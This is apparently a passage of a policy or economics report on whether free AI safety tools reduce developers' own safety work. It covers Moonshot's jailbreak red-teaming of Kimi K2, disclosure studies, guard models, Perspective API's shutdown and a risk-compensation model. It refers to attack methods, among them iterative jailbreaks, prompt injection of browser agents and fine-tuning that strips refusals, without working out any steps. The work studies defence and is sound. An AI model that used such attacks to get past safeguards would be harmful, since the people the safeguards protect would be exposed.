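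These statements describe the tools' purpose and don't measure their effect. Mozilla gives no figures on how many of its users had never tested before or how much work they did afterwards. François and colleagues base their account of developers' difficulties partly on the AI Alliance, an industry group, and infer from that account what better tools could achieve. Even if both are right about newcomers, established testers might be cutting back by more than newcomers add. A company that uses a free scanner might also have started testing because a law or customer required it, rather than because of the scanner.

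Several of the people making this case also have an interest in it. Staff of Meta and ROOST, which both release free safety tools, helped write the paper. Mozilla sells a managed edition of its scanner with nearly 500 probes for weaknesses that are not yet public. Mozilla therefore benefits when beginners continue their safety work, because some may become paying customers, which would raise their own safety investment. But Mozilla would earn the same fee from a company that bought the managed edition and dismissed its only tester.

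There is some sign that free tools crowd in safety work by other toolmakers. Mozilla used garak's free scanning engine and put its own effort into new probes, an interface and reporting. Without garak, it might have built its own engine or released nothing.

Toolmakers could test their claim about newcomers fairly easily. Mozilla could ask each company that requests a free assessment how many hours it spent on testing in the past three months, then ask again six months later. If Mozilla had more requests than it could handle, it could choose at random which companies to serve first and compare their hours with those of the companies that had to wait.

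### Moonshot's red-teaming of Kimi K2

At least one developer has published an account of using a free tool on its own model. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot red-teamed Kimi K2 with Promptfoo, the open-source testing program, and compared the model with three other open models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so Moonshot has far more resources than the pharmacy, but it faced the same choice between building its own tests and borrowing some.

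Moonshot selected 47 of Promptfoo's test types in five groups and ran them with several attack strategies. Promptfoo generated the prompts and analysed the replies. For each pairing of a test type and a strategy, Moonshot used three prompts, or six where the pairing worked in both English and Chinese. People then reviewed the results over several rounds, and each test set had a single reviewer to keep the judgments consistent.

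The table gives the percentage of tests passed with plain prompts and with one of the harder strategies, which Moonshot calls iterative jailbreak.

| Group | Test types | Kimi K2, plain prompts | Kimi K2, iterative jailbreak | Other three models, iterative jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 9 | 98 | 92 | 67 to 75 |
| Crime | 11 | 100 | 58 | 21 to 53 |
| Misinformation | 11 | 97 | 64 | 54 to 84 |
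| Privacy | 5 | 100 | 77 | 93 to 100 |
| Security | 11 | 78 | 44 | 44 to 78 |

Moonshot published some results that are unfavorable to its own model. Under this strategy, Kimi K2 did best of the four models on harmful content and crime, but it came last on privacy and tied for last on security. The pass rates behind these group figures are quite noisy, because each pairing had only three to six prompts and one odd reply changes its pass rate by a sixth or more.

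Moonshot acknowledges that human review makes the results partly subjective, and that some tests suit agents that call outside tools better than they suit a plain language model. It also found that harder strategies did not always beat plain prompts, because some prompts lost their meaning after several rounds of rewriting. A pass on such a prompt is weak evidence of safety, and a team that looked only at the pass rates would not know. Moonshot needed people who could spot the problem by reading the prompts and replies, a skill that a newcomer may lack.

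In this case, Moonshot used a free tool, Promptfoo, alongside its own work. Its staff chose the tests, checked which languages each one supported and reviewed the replies. The case is weaker evidence that the tool caused the work. Moonshot chose Promptfoo because it could evaluate models at scale, and without it the company might have skipped red-teaming or built something itself. The developers of K2-V2, a different model with a similar name, set up their own red-teaming pipeline. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the pipeline drew 14,700 test samples from 72 datasets and that the model gave the desired response to 86% of them.

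It is also unclear whether Moonshot's tests led to any fixes. The safety section of its report describes none. The company's list of Kimi K2's known limitations includes overlong answers and trouble with tools and large software projects, but no safety failures.

Moonshot did not continue the practice in its February 2026 report on the successor model. The main text of *Kimi K2.5* (2026) covers reasoning, coding, images, video and computer use, but has no section on safety or red-teaming. The closest it comes is a benchmark of how well the model finds known security holes in software, which measures a capability rather than a safeguard. Moonshot announced the next model in July in *Kimi K3* (2026) and promised more details of its evaluations in a separate technical report, which may or may not include red-teaming.

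Moonshot may have tested Kimi K2.5 without publishing the results. Still, Promptfoo remained free, and a second round of tests should have taken less work than the first because the staff already knew the program. If a free tool and experience with it were enough to keep a developer publishing such tests, we would expect Moonshot to have published results for Kimi K2.5.

### When outsiders run the tests

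Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run these tools on it. The AVID records list Moonshot only as Kimi K2's developer and name Together AI, a hosting company, as the deployer of the tested copy. Outsiders have also tested Kimi K3, including in Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came from two government institutes.

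Outside testing adds to the total effort spent on a system's safety but not to the developer's own. In the example of 100 developers, if volunteers spent 15 staff-weeks scanning the systems of the 40 who still do nothing, total effort would rise from 220 weeks to 235. Those 40 developers might then start repairing the faults the volunteers found, which would be crowding in. But established testers might expect volunteers to catch the obvious problems and cut their own hours further.

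The pharmacy can't expect much help from volunteers. They have more reason to test a model that millions of people use than one pharmacy's chatbot, and they don't have the pharmacy's list of ingredients. If they tested the open-weight model underneath the chatbot, their results would not cover the instructions and filters the pharmacy had added.

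## What do developers' published disclosures show?

Moonshot's red-teaming of Kimi K2 is public only because Moonshot chose to publish it. Most other developers' safety work is also visible only through what they put in model cards (documents that accompany a model), system cards (similar documents that can cover a whole product), technical reports and websites. Several research teams have counted what these sources contain. Their counts are good evidence of what developers publish, but much weaker evidence of how much safety work developers do, and almost no evidence of whether free tools have changed that amount.

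### How disclosures can mislead

The developers most interested in safety may also be the first to adopt free tools. Suppose 20 developers adopt a free scanner and 80 don't. The adopters would have spent 10 staff-weeks a year on safety without it and now spend 7, while the others spend none either way. A survey would find that adopters do 7 weeks more safety work than non-adopters. Its authors might conclude that the scanner encourages safety work, although it actually cut the adopters' effort by 3 weeks. In general,

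observed gap = effect of the tool on adopters + gap that would have existed anyway

which here is 7 = −3 + 10. The survey measures only the 7.

The opposite error is also possible. Developers without their own red team may adopt free scanners while those with one ignore them. If adopters go from no safety work to 2 weeks and non-adopters spend 10 weeks throughout, the scanner will appear to have cut safety work by 8 weeks, even though it added 2. To avoid both errors, a researcher would need to know what the same developers did before the tool appeared, or find similar developers who missed out on it by chance.

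Published results also show only the minimum number of developers that run safety tests, because some may test without publishing. If 5 of 30 developers publish results from their own tests, and those 5 are truthful, between 5 and 30 ran tests. If 10 truthfully publish results the next year, the range becomes 10 to 30. The number that ran tests could therefore have fallen from 25 to 12 while the number publishing results doubled. Free tools could plausibly produce this pattern, because a developer that tests less than before can still publish more by pasting a scanner's failure rates into a model card.

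### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information on 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as placing orders or updating customer records with little supervision. The team chose them from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. The product also had to be popular, or its developer had to be prominent or worth at least $1 billion. Many of these companies probably count as smaller developers in the sense used here, but they are much bigger than the fifteen-person pharmacy. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller or newer agents may follow different patterns.

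The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, including eight about safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), the risks the developer evaluated, its internal test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards or procedures for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents, or 56%.

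| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields without public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only 8 of the 30 agents had known incidents or security concerns, so as many as 22 of the 135 blanks could mean that nobody had reported a problem. It matters more that the team found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

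The companies disclosed far more about subjects other than safety, where only 92 of 1,110 fields (about 8%) were blank. The blanks on safety therefore don't come from companies that document nothing.

Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these agents and also the models they run on. Nearly all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, although some Chinese developers use their own.

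The Index can't establish that safety evaluation is falling further behind deployment, although it may well be. Staufer describes "the widening gap between the pace of deployment and the pace of safety evaluation" in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, but the team recorded what developers published and didn't test any agents. It also chose different kinds of agents from those in the 2024 edition and kept only nine fields unchanged, so comparing the two editions doesn't show how the same companies' work changed.

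### Reliance, secrecy or neglect

A company that leaves safety fields blank in its disclosures might be relying on tests by the maker of its model, keeping its own results private, or doing little testing. The first case would be crowding out if the company would otherwise have run the tests itself. In the second, the company may not have cut its testing at all. In the third, it might have done little testing regardless of what the model's maker provided.

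The Index does not show whether companies that build agents rely on model developers' safety work. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini publish long safety reports on their models, and most companies that build on those models publish little about the safety of their agents. That pattern is consistent with reliance, but Staufer and colleagues did not count tests of the underlying model alone as tests of the agent, so a company that studied Anthropic's results carefully and decided they were enough would have the same blank entry as one that never looked at them.

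The five Chinese agents provide a rough comparison because their developers run their own models and can't leave the testing to OpenAI or Anthropic. If developers were silent mainly because they relied on an upstream provider, we would expect these developers to publish more. Yet the team found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents, and Moonshot's agent tied for last place, with information in just one of the eight safety fields. Moonshot had published its tests of Kimi K2 by then, but those covered the model rather than the agent. These findings suggest that developers can be silent even without an upstream provider to rely on. However, five agents is a very small sample, and Chinese companies may have different reasons for publishing or withholding information.

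The reliance explanation also fits enterprise agents poorly. Nine of the 13 let customers choose among models from different makers, so no single maker's tests cover every model a customer might run. A developer that filled gaps in upstream testing would have more testing to do for these agents, but they have the highest share of blank safety fields.

Relying entirely on the model maker would be unwise. The harm an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions it has, and the model maker can't know, for example, that a pharmacy has let its agent issue refunds. NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K2.5 for other developers, warns on the model's page that building a model into a larger system requires additional testing with data from the intended use.

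It is hard to rule out that companies ran tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues sent each company its draft entry and allowed four weeks for corrections. Just under a quarter responded in some form, and only four made substantive comments. A company that had forgotten to publicise its tests could have mentioned them in its response, but one that wanted to keep its results private had no reason to, because the team was going to publish the corrected entries.

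Perplexity has done safety work that does not fill the relevant fields for its browser agent, Comet. It has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection from web pages, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. Outside security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025, but an incident alone is poor evidence that a developer neglected safety. Claude Code also has a known incident, and it is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

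What companies choose to document is somewhat better evidence of neglect. All but five of the agents had at least one documented compliance standard, such as the security certifications that business customers ask for, and nine had published capability scores, often without safety results. These companies can clearly produce documents when they want to. They may think of safety mainly as data security and never have considered testing what their agents do, or they may have run such tests and disliked the results.

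An auditor who promised confidentiality could find out which companies had unpublished tests. The auditor could also ask who had read the model maker's safety report and what they decided not to test as a result, to distinguish companies that relied on the report from those that simply neglected testing. A change in the model maker's own testing would provide stronger evidence. If OpenAI stopped testing for some hazard and companies that build on its models then began testing for it themselves, OpenAI's earlier tests had probably been crowding out theirs.

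### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have fewer upstream safeguards to rely on, since many train their own models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined what the most popular of these developers report. In October 2025 they ranked organisations by total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They chose the most downloaded model from each of the top ten that had released general-purpose models that year. They also examined six image and video models, chosen because people commonly use them to make deepfakes.

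The team searched the documentation of these models for five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Language models that report it (of 10) | Image and video models that report it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 | 0 |

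Tampering here means changing the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it on harmful examples until it stops refusing requests. Only OpenAI reported testing for this. It deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm before release and published the results in a separate paper. Reports on training data ranged from a few sentences for Alibaba's Qwen3 to a whole section for IBM's Granite 3.3. None of the five safeguards appeared in the documentation for DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 or Llada-8B.

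Casper and colleagues suggest that when a safeguard is missing from the documentation, developers may not be using it, may be using it without reporting it, or may lack methods that work. If the methods don't work, crowding out can hardly be the explanation, because a free tool cannot replace work that nobody yet knows how to do well. This applies especially to tamper resistance, since Casper and colleagues report that outside testers can undo even the best current training for it with several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

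Removing harmful training data is more practical than making a model tamper-resistant. Casper and colleagues cite one team whose filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. UK AISI, the British institute that publishes Inspect, has found that such filtering works on open protein models, though later fine-tuning may weaken its effect. Neglect is therefore a more plausible explanation for the four language-model developers that don't mention filtering for safety than for the ten that don't mention tamper resistance, although those four may have filtered their data without reporting it.

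The study has little information on borrowed guard models because Casper and colleagues left guards out, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. They do note that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released their own guards. All three are among the six developers that report removing harmful material from training data. This is probably a small example of the selection problem, in which the companies most interested in safety do both. Even if a survey found that guard-makers report more safeguards, it would not show that making a guard leads a company to filter its data.

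In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed documentation for the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific information, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model.

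The low figure for use policies depends heavily on one company. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues didn't count it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample. If Alibaba added a link to the policy on each card, the share of models with a policy would rise from 21.2% to 40.4% without any new policy work.

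The figures on safety information have a similar weakness, because Chae and colleagues measured its depth by counting keywords. A warning that a model might help an attacker can contain the same keywords as a detailed account of tests for that danger. Chae and colleagues criticize many safety sections for giving general warnings without explaining what the developer tested or how the model failed.

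Their analysis also suggests that comparing tool users with other developers is a poor way to look for crowding out. The number of keywords varied a lot from one developer to another, but a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Developers seem to have their own documentation habits, which a researcher could easily mistake for an effect of the tool. Comparing each developer with its own earlier releases would be safer, provided its documentation habits hadn't changed at the same time.

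It can also be hard to tell which developers have received upstream help. Some train their models on another model's answers, or use another model to judge which answers are good. Their models may then pick up the other model's way of refusing harmful requests, even if the developer never downloads a safety tool. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this use of other models in a standard way. A survey would therefore count some developers as working without upstream help when they had received it, which could hide part of the effect being measured.

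### A borrowed guard at HubSpot

Staufer and colleagues describe one company, HubSpot, that names another developer's safety tools as its safeguard. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents from templates. It runs on OpenAI's models and uses PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of free safety tools that includes Llama Guard, as a protective layer. HubSpot also had a security firm, PacketLabs, carry out a penetration test, a simulated attack to find security holes, but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues mention no tests by HubSpot itself of how the agents behave.

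This case fits either hypothesis about free tools. HubSpot might have built and tested its own filter if Meta hadn't given one away, or it might have launched Breeze with no filter. HubSpot has also done some safety work that Meta's tools don't cover. By default, a Breeze agent needs a person's approval before it acts, but customers can set up agents that run without it. Permissions also limit which tools and data an agent can use.

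Moonshot's account of its Promptfoo tests was more useful than HubSpot's disclosure. A similar account from HubSpot might cover which hazards the guard is meant to detect, how often it wrongly blocks a message, and how long staff spent checking this. Readers could then see how much work HubSpot had added to Meta's, but not what safety work it would have done without PurpleLlama.

A borrowed guard can also leave it unclear who should test the finished product. Suppose the pharmacy builds its chatbot on Breeze. Meta has tested the guard on its own data, OpenAI has tested the model, and HubSpot has combined the two. The pharmacy then adds its instructions and product list. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform such as HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and that its customers can't inspect the model underneath. All four companies could publish accurate accounts of their own safety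 work even if no one had tested the finished chatbot.

### Outside tests of Kimi K3

Outside tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a developer chooses to publish. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. It did much worse than the leading US models but better than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks in June. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws or from attacking a simulated company network.

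This result shows a weakness in Kimi K3, but not whether its safeguards are worse than its rivals', because the two institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities. The assessment covered only cyberattacks, and the institutes describe it as preliminary.

Moonshot's main report on Kimi K2.5 left out red-teaming, but that isn't enough to conclude that the company cut back on testing and then shipped a less safe model. Kimi K2 had already done poorly on security, and the institutes used quite different tests on Kimi K3. Moonshot could also have put a lot of work into other hazards in the meantime. Outside tests of a model's behavior don't measure how many hours its developer spent on safety.

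Testers may also have trouble telling whose safeguard they are testing. Anzen Research, which published an independent audit of Kimi K3, warns that some of its refusal figures partly reflect filtering by the company that hosted the model. The model's scores for persuasion and misaligned behaviour also changed several-fold between two configurations. If a host's filter blocks a harmful request, a tester might credit the developer, Moonshot, with a safeguard that the host supplied. Running the same model with and without the filter would separate the host's safeguards from the model's own.

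### Missing figures on effort

None of these studies measured the staff hours or money developers spent on safety, so counting blank fields or keywords does not fill the gap in direct studies that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted. The 2026 edition's explanation of why companies may underinvest is based on their incentives, not on measured spending.

Staufer and colleagues are well placed to collect some of the missing figures, since they already write to every company in the Index and promise to keep the correspondence confidential. They could ask each company how many hours it spent on safety in the past year, which free tools it used, and whether it tested the model, the guard or the finished product. Repeating the questions each year would show whether hours rose or fell after a company adopted a tool. But companies gave substantive comments on only four of 30 agents last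 time, so most of the answers might come from those with the most safety work to report.

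## How do companies use free safety tools in practice?

Published documents rarely record how many hours a company spends on safety, so some researchers ask the people who build AI systems how they work. Existing surveys, interview studies and analyses of code describe practice at a single moment, and none seems to have measured a company's own safety work before and after it adopted a free tool. Changes in the supply of free tools offer another clue, since a company that loses a tool has to decide whether to do the work itself.

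### Surveys of people who build AI systems

The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and focused on the 86 survey responses about AI agents already in use or in a pilot. Most of the researchers work at American universities, and the rest at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

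Of the deployed agents, 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Three quarters of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on testing different versions with users. Since 70% used ready-made models without retraining them, many teams must have used such a model and still checked its output themselves.

But these checks mostly test whether the agent does its job. One interviewed team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and an employee who looks for mistakes in its paperwork probably isn't testing whether it can be made to leak patient records. Teams handled security largely by limiting what their agents could do. For example, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A free scanner can't determine how much an agent should be allowed to do, so it is unlikely to crowd out this kind of safety work.

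Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through AI events, an online course and professional networks, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. They studied what agents do, how teams build and evaluate them, and what goes wrong, but not whether a free tool replaced earlier work. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports hour-long interviews in Korean with five practitioners who build products such as banking chatbots. The interviewers asked how teams "discover, diagnose, and address failures" in their systems, which is also a question about current practice. Five people are too few to show how common any practice is.

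Toolmakers publish much bigger numbers, but these count users. Webster and D'Angelo claim in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used their red-teaming program and that 130,000 are active each month. That leaves about 220,000 past users who don't use it in a typical month. Some may have run one scan and lost interest, while others may test only before a release. Help Net Security lists two large Chinese banks, ICBC and China Merchants Bank, among the users of Tencent's free scanner AI-Infra-Guard, along with China Telecom and Lenovo. Like download counts, this list shows that companies use the tool, but not whether it replaces their own safety work. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites a report by Mozilla, Krikorian's employer, that 79% of developers build with open models, but this figure doesn't show how they test them.

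### Start-ups with ties to large technology firms

For *Ethical AI development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed 225 AI start-ups between January and March 2021, about 6% of those they contacted. Almost half had fewer than eleven employees, and 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. Start-ups that shared data with large technology firms were more likely to have such principles and to take costly steps to follow them, such as dropping training data or turning down a sale.

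*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) later reported 376 responses, with almost the same share, 59%, answering yes to "Do you have ethical AI principles?" A start-up can answer yes without acting on its principles. Of the start-ups with principles, only 28% had dropped training data because of them and 9% had turned down business, according to Boston University's *Ethics and AI Startups* (2021), an early summary of the survey. The others may have ignored their principles or never faced such a choice. The summary also suggests that large technology firms may be setting norms where governments have not.

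If large firms did pass on their norms, this would be a form of crowding in. But large firms might also prefer partners that already have principles, as Bessen and colleagues note. A third factor could also explain both the principles and the partnership. For example, a start-up that hopes to sell to hospitals may write an ethics policy to reassure them and seek a large partner for its data. A one-time survey can't establish which came first.

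Bessen and colleagues compared start-ups with similar recorded characteristics and used a statistical correction for companies that didn't reply. Neither method can correct for unrecorded differences, such as how much a founder cares about ethics. Because the response rate was low, such differences could skew the results a lot. If start-ups with principles were twice as likely to reply, the true share with principles would be about 41% instead of 58%.

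The link between sharing data with technology firms and having ethical AI principles recurs in different versions of the research, including Bessen and Impink's *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*. The link with earlier funding is less consistent, since the 2021 summary found none and the 2022 paper reported one. Even if these effects were proven, they would tell us only a little about free safety tools, because sharing data is a closer relationship than downloading a guard model, and having principles is not the same as testing a product.

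### Three ways to use a free tool

Individual cases show what companies do with free tools in more detail, though not how common each response is.

Some users switch on a ready-made filter and add little else. Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a plugin that sent posts to Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for toxicity. The plugin came with default thresholds and could warn the person posting or flag the post for a moderator. On a Discourse support page, one forum administrator wrote that "basically I do not have a toxicity tool except this API" and put off looking for another. The administrator had considered a Google language model but thought it inadequate. This is only one person's remark, and the forum's moderators may well have done a lot of work by hand.

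AI developers have relied on the same service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Many studies converted Perspective's score into a yes-or-no label using a threshold such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold.

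Using the same tool to filter training data and grade the model can hide the tool's mistakes. Perspective flags African-American English as toxic too often, so a developer who filters with it removes too much of that dialect, and the model learns less of it. If the developer then grades the model with Perspective, the score doesn't reflect this loss. A separate test written by the developer's own staff might have caught it.

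Other users adapt a free tool to their own needs. Even the Perspective plugin let each forum choose between a standard model, which could flag a friendly message that contained a swear word, and an alternative that was much less sensitive to such messages. Discourse staff report that customers now use a language-model feature that they can adapt to their own community. Moonshot adapted the tests rather than the policy when it picked Promptfoo tests for Kimi K2 and had people review the results. Neither case is a documented example of a company supplying its own policy, data and tests together.

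Adapting a tool also creates work that continues after launch. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track versions of a guard model's written policy no more carefully than they tracked versions of models. If the pharmacy rewrote its policy in March and the number of wrongly blocked customers doubled in April, it would struggle to find out why without the old policy and a fixed set of test messages.

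More testing by companies that build applications could also lead developers of frontier models to test less, which would be crowding out in the opposite direction. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a framework for such testing, intended to complement the model developers' own tests, but warns that it may shift the burden away from those developers.

A third group builds something new because the available tools don't fit. François and colleagues noted that developers often struggle to find classifiers with the behaviour, speed and performance they need. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes guards developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase for a search engine over financial reports and a chatbot that answers questions about cash management. A bank may want its chatbot to refuse to give financial advice or to stay on one subject, and Lakara and colleagues argue that the categories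 in general filters such as Llama Guard 3 are too broad for this.

Lakara and colleagues started with 500 harmless queries that users had sent to the search engine and 250 sent to the chatbot. One language model then wrote realistic queries that broke the bank's rules, while a second tried to tell them from real ones. The second model's explanations helped improve the first model's instructions. The researchers used the results to train small guard models, including one based on Gemma-3-1B, a free open-weight model from Google. They tested the guards on 781 real queries that people had labelled.

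The table compares the guards by accuracy and by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe queries. The last row is calculated from the numbers of safe and unsafe queries in the tests.

| Guard | Prompt injection: accuracy | Prompt injection: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B trained with Fence | 95% | 0.92 | 76% | 0.66 |
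| GPT-5.2 with written instructions | 78% | 0.73 | 72% | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-1B without this training | 80% | 0.45 | 77% | 0.44 |
| Letting every query through | 80% | 0.45 | 77% | 0.44 |

Gemma without the training scored the same as a guard that never blocks anything. The trained version did much better on prompt injection but was still weak at spotting off-topic questions. GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone who knew the bank had written its instructions, instead of another language model.

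The comparison doesn't include Llama Guard, so it doesn't show that a free guard would have failed. Still, the bank's own staff built something a free guard could have replaced, and they built it on a free model. The training ran on a modest graphics processor. Most of the work probably went into defining the rules, adjusting the method and labelling the test queries. The fifteen-person pharmacy might manage the computing but not this other work, and before launch it would have no customer messages to start from.

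### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective's shutdown gives us a chance to see what users do when a free tool disappears. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017, and at its peak the tool handled 500 million requests a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw planned to stop accepting usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool.

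What users do next could reveal how the free tool had affected their own work, although each response has more than one explanation.

| User's response | What it suggests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work in-house | The tool had replaced work the user was willing to do | Whether the user would have done it earlier, when it cost more |
| Switches to another free tool | The user still wants a filter | What the user would do if no free tool existed |
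| Does nothing | The tool had provided filtering the user would not otherwise have had | Whether the filter had been useful |
| Closes the comments section | The tool had helped make the section practical | Whether other costs had risen too |

A company that loses a free safety tool could realistically close the feature the tool protected. Jigsaw's *Case Studies* describes how trolls overran the comments at the Spanish newspaper El País, which saw Perspective, Jigsaw's free comment filter, as a chance to keep the section open. If a newspaper in that position lost the filter and closed its comments, its moderation hours would fall, but readers would not encounter more abuse there.

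Discourse has been contacting customers who used the plugin and directing them to its own language-model workflows. It describes the models for these workflows as very cheap and includes them in every hosting plan. These forums are switching to another ready-made tool at little or no extra charge. We can't tell whether the forums would have built a filter or hired moderators if Discourse had offered nothing. A researcher could learn more by comparing how many posts moderators review by hand before and after the switch, both in forums that used Perspective and in similar forums that didn't.

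Academic researchers have mostly not built a replacement either. Perspective's closure prompted Hartmann and colleagues to save its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare future tools with Perspective. This work didn't supply a new filter.

Companies that switch to another free tool can also remain dependent on outside providers. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's free moderation service covers thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI may change the underlying model without changing the model name that users enter in their requests. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures and where that definition stops applying.

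Hartmann and colleagues attribute the lack of an alternative to Perspective more to academic incentives than to Perspective itself, because universities and conferences give little credit for maintaining shared tools. If they are right, researchers might have built no such tool even if Perspective had not existed. Perspective may also have discouraged them. It performed poorly at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions but still beat academic models, so a research group had little to gain from building a slightly worse tool. That resembles Varian's best-shot case, in which only one party builds.

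Jigsaw had earlier retrained Perspective without labelling the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark also changed. Users could have noticed such a shift by rescoring the same hundred messages every month. That takes very little work, but someone has to keep doing it even after the tool seems to be working well.

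### Promptfoo's new owner and its free limit

The sale of Promptfoo is a weaker test of reliance, because the free program is still available. OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March 2026, before the deal had closed, and planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. By 9 November, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, with a new release in October and the same free limit of 10,000 probes a month.

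Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep supporting other companies' models. Some users may still object to testing OpenAI's models with a program that OpenAI owns, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that a measuring tool should be independent of what it measures. A change of owner need not create that problem. In 2022, for example, Meta transferred Dynabench, its benchmarking platform, to the industry consortium MLCommons instead of closing it.

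The monthly limit may be better evidence of reliance than the sale is. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* explains that some tests need a language model to write attacks and grade the replies, which costs money. If the pharmacy ran 200 attacks that each took one request, or probe, it could run the set 50 times a month. An attack that rewrites its prompts after every refusal might take ten requests, and if every attack did, the pharmacy could run the set only five times. The limit therefore barely affects a beginner who runs one scan, but it could restrict a company that tests with difficult attacks after every change.

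A company that reaches Promptfoo's free limit of 10,000 probes might pay for more, which would raise its own safety investment. It might instead move some tests to garak or PyRIT, which are both still free, or write its own. If it simply tested less, the free allowance had probably been supporting work that the company would not pay for. If Promptfoo's usage records showed an unusually large number of companies stopping just below the limit, that would suggest they test as much as they do only because it is free.

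## Do developers who feel protected take more risk?

A developer that installs a free safety tool may feel protected enough to try something riskier, and can end up with a more dangerous product even if it keeps its whole safety budget. Economists call this risk compensation. In the forum post *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), Philip Trammell distinguishes it from crowding out. When outsiders do safety work, a developer may respond by doing less of its own (crowding out), deploying a more capable system (risk compensation), or both.

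Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 10,000 questions about orders each month and gives 100 harmful replies. The pharmacy installs a free guard that catches 60 of them and misses 40, and its staff spend as many hours on safety as before. The manager is reassured and lets the chatbot answer another 5,000 questions a month, about combining medicines, that used to go to a pharmacist. If 4% of those replies are harmful and the guard catches 60% of the harmful ones, 80 more get through. Customers now receive 120 harmful replies a month, up from 100 before the guard. A survey of safety hours would show no change. Customers also get answers at midnight that they couldn't get before, so the extra harm alone doesn't make the manager's decision a bad one.

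### Trammell's model of one developer

Trammell isolates risk compensation by assuming that the developer does no safety work of its own, so outsiders have nothing to crowd out. Outsiders supply an amount of safety work S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is or how widely it deploys it. If the system causes a disaster, the developer's payoff is zero. Otherwise the payoff is C + k, where k is how much better the developer considers life without the system than life after the disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−C/S), so it falls as capability rises and improves with more safety work. The developer picks the C that maximises its expected payoff:

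exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

C* = max(0, S − k)

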